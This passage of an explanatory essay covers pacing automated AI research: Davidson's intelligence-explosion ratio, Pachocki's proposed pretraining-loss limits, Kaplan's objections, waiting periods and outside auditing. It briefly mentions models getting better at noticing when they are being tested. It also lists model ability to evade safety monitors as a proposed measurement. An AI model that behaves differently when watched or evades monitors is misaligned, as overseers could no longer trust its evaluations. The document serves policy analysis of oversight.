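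The equal weighting of labour and experiments is a guess. The compute estimates in Barnett's catalogue suggest that many past methods needed little testing, which favours small groups, but companies' large experiment budgets suggest that current research needs a lot of testing. OpenAI's agents are also much better at monitoring training runs than at writing difficult code, and monitoring skill is most valuable to organisations with many runs.

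Price is another obstacle for small groups. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. At the median rate, ten researchers working 250 days a year would use $6 million of AI. A well-funded start-up could pay that, but most university groups could not. The price of a given ability should fall as methods improve, but by then the large companies will have better agents, including some they don't sell. Commenters quoted by Mowshowitz point out that Anthropic's acceleration shows up clearly only when its unreleased models are counted.

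Automation could also slow the spread of methods. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, but if AI agents do the research, fewer people need to know each method. A company can keep the agents and their notes on its own servers. It might then keep an advance to itself for longer than the few months rivals have recently taken to catch up, unless someone steals the model or finds the method independently.

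Scale-dependent advances favour large computers more directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether they also limit how far automated research can go on a fixed stock of chips. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a ratio,

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs).

If r is above about 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner and capabilities rise rapidly without new hardware, whereas below 1 progress dwindles. Past measurements of r may be too high, because companies kept increasing training compute, which raised the value of methods they had already found.

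Davidson works through an example with invented numbers:

1. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using newer methods, with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026.
2. It would have taken 10^26 FLOP to match the second model with the 2025 methods, so the company calculates a gain of 3.3.
3. For an explosion on fixed hardware, the right comparison uses the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. Matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5×10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5.

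Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these gains, so the correction reduces r by about a quarter (ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 = 0.76). A measured r of 1.5 would stay above 1, but a measured r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in that time. With comparisons every three months and methods arriving evenly, the same example gives a correction of about 6%.

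The argument therefore depends on how companies take their measurements, and outsiders can only guess how they do this. Davidson asks companies to publish how well their new methods perform when limited to the previous year's training compute, which would be one of the more useful figures for a government to have. If r is well above 1, a company could improve its models rapidly on the chips it already owns, without making its training runs larger or crossing a higher compute threshold.

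### Limits based on pretraining loss

A limit on results would cover such a company even if its training runs did not grow. Pretraining loss is a candidate because it falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text that it has not trained on and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

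loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI abilities come from one process, learning to predict text, and that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set safety standards. According to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, this would work whatever "the degree of automation of the development process". A regulator would not have to establish whether a person or an AI agent had found the method.

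Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own code, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. The common limits would therefore hold until developers reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

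The limit could come into force soon. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of about 0.90. Getting from there to 0.70 would have taken nine years at the rate Cotra and Denain measured up to early 2026, but would take 15 months at the rate since then.

Kaplan's reply contains three objections. The first is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, which he illustrates with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

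| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The three models with nearly the same loss differ by 22 points. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

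OpenAI's longer record supports him. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss would have covered hardly any of the progress in that period, which included the arrival of reasoning models. It would have been more useful in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

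Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a developer could easily change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. A company close to the limit would have a strong incentive to do so.

Companies' loss figures are hard to compare even when they are honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict words equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. If the first uses 1.5 tokens per word and the second uses two, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. A limit of 0.7 per token would stop only the second. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and measuring it on the same secret text. At present each company uses its own data, so outsiders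 can compare only the shapes of the loss curves.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Kaplan also warns that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train, then make a larger jump once the limit rose. Davidson fears a similar jump if Plan A collapsed.

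These objections count against using loss alone, and Pachocki had already proposed combining it with other measurements. Loss also has an advantage over capability tests, because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts and use it to forecast how strong the pretrained model will be. A limit based on loss can therefore take effect before the finished model exists. Mowshowitz reports that one METR staff member thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

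Kaplan would add three measurements: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would work together with a waiting period that Amodei has proposed, in which a company would wait a set number of days after training a new frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. If a company trained such a model every four months and waited 30 days, its researchers would work with the older model about a quarter of the time. Testers would have a month to find problems, but the wait would slow research only slightly unless it was much longer.

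### Reporting on automated research

All these proposals depend on internal company data. Anthropic plans to publish how it divides its compute and how much of its research AI performs, which would supply some of that data. But a government that wanted to limit research compute would first have to define it, since the same chips can test both new optimisers and safety techniques.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition for use in laws or voluntary commitments. It is meant to be simple enough for experts to agree on and hard to escape by renaming a project. Doubtful cases would count as capabilities work, because Westover and Sheffield consider missing such work worse than including something harmless. Companies could still use their remaining compute for narrowly defined safety research and product development,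 and for giving outsiders access to models. If these exemptions caused too many disputes, Westover and Sheffield would drop some.

The definition treats activities that use little compute as negligible. This keeps the reports manageable but leaves out many of the small experiments in which people discover methods, so the limit would mainly slow large-scale testing and the training of new models.

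The degree of automation is even harder to report. The available measures include lines of code, staff surveys, success rates on tasks and benchmark trends, and each can mislead. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence. The public could not have found these mistakes without outside reviewers.

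METR can do such reviews only when a company invites it. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors in the companies permanently, so that they could verify measurements on models that nobody else can use. They could see the loss curves, how the company divides its compute, and logs of what agents did. They would still need the right to report problems to a government, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient.

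At present, there are very few binding rules. Pachocki's common limits and Amodei's waiting period are only proposals. In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement, but nobody could have forced it to. Its acceleration threshold is part of its own policy, which it can change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has linked the discussion of perplexity to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also a voluntary agreement, under which companies agreed to establish safety standards. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

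Some existing laws could make a promise enforceable. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing for a share sale, so Anthropic took a greater legal risk by putting its sentence about the threshold in such a filing than it would have by putting it in a blog post. California can fine a large frontier developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which could include a loss limit or a reporting duty. But the company could later remove either one. The maximum fine is also $1 million per violation, about the value of the AI that 417 OpenAI researchers use in a day at the median rate of $2,400 each.
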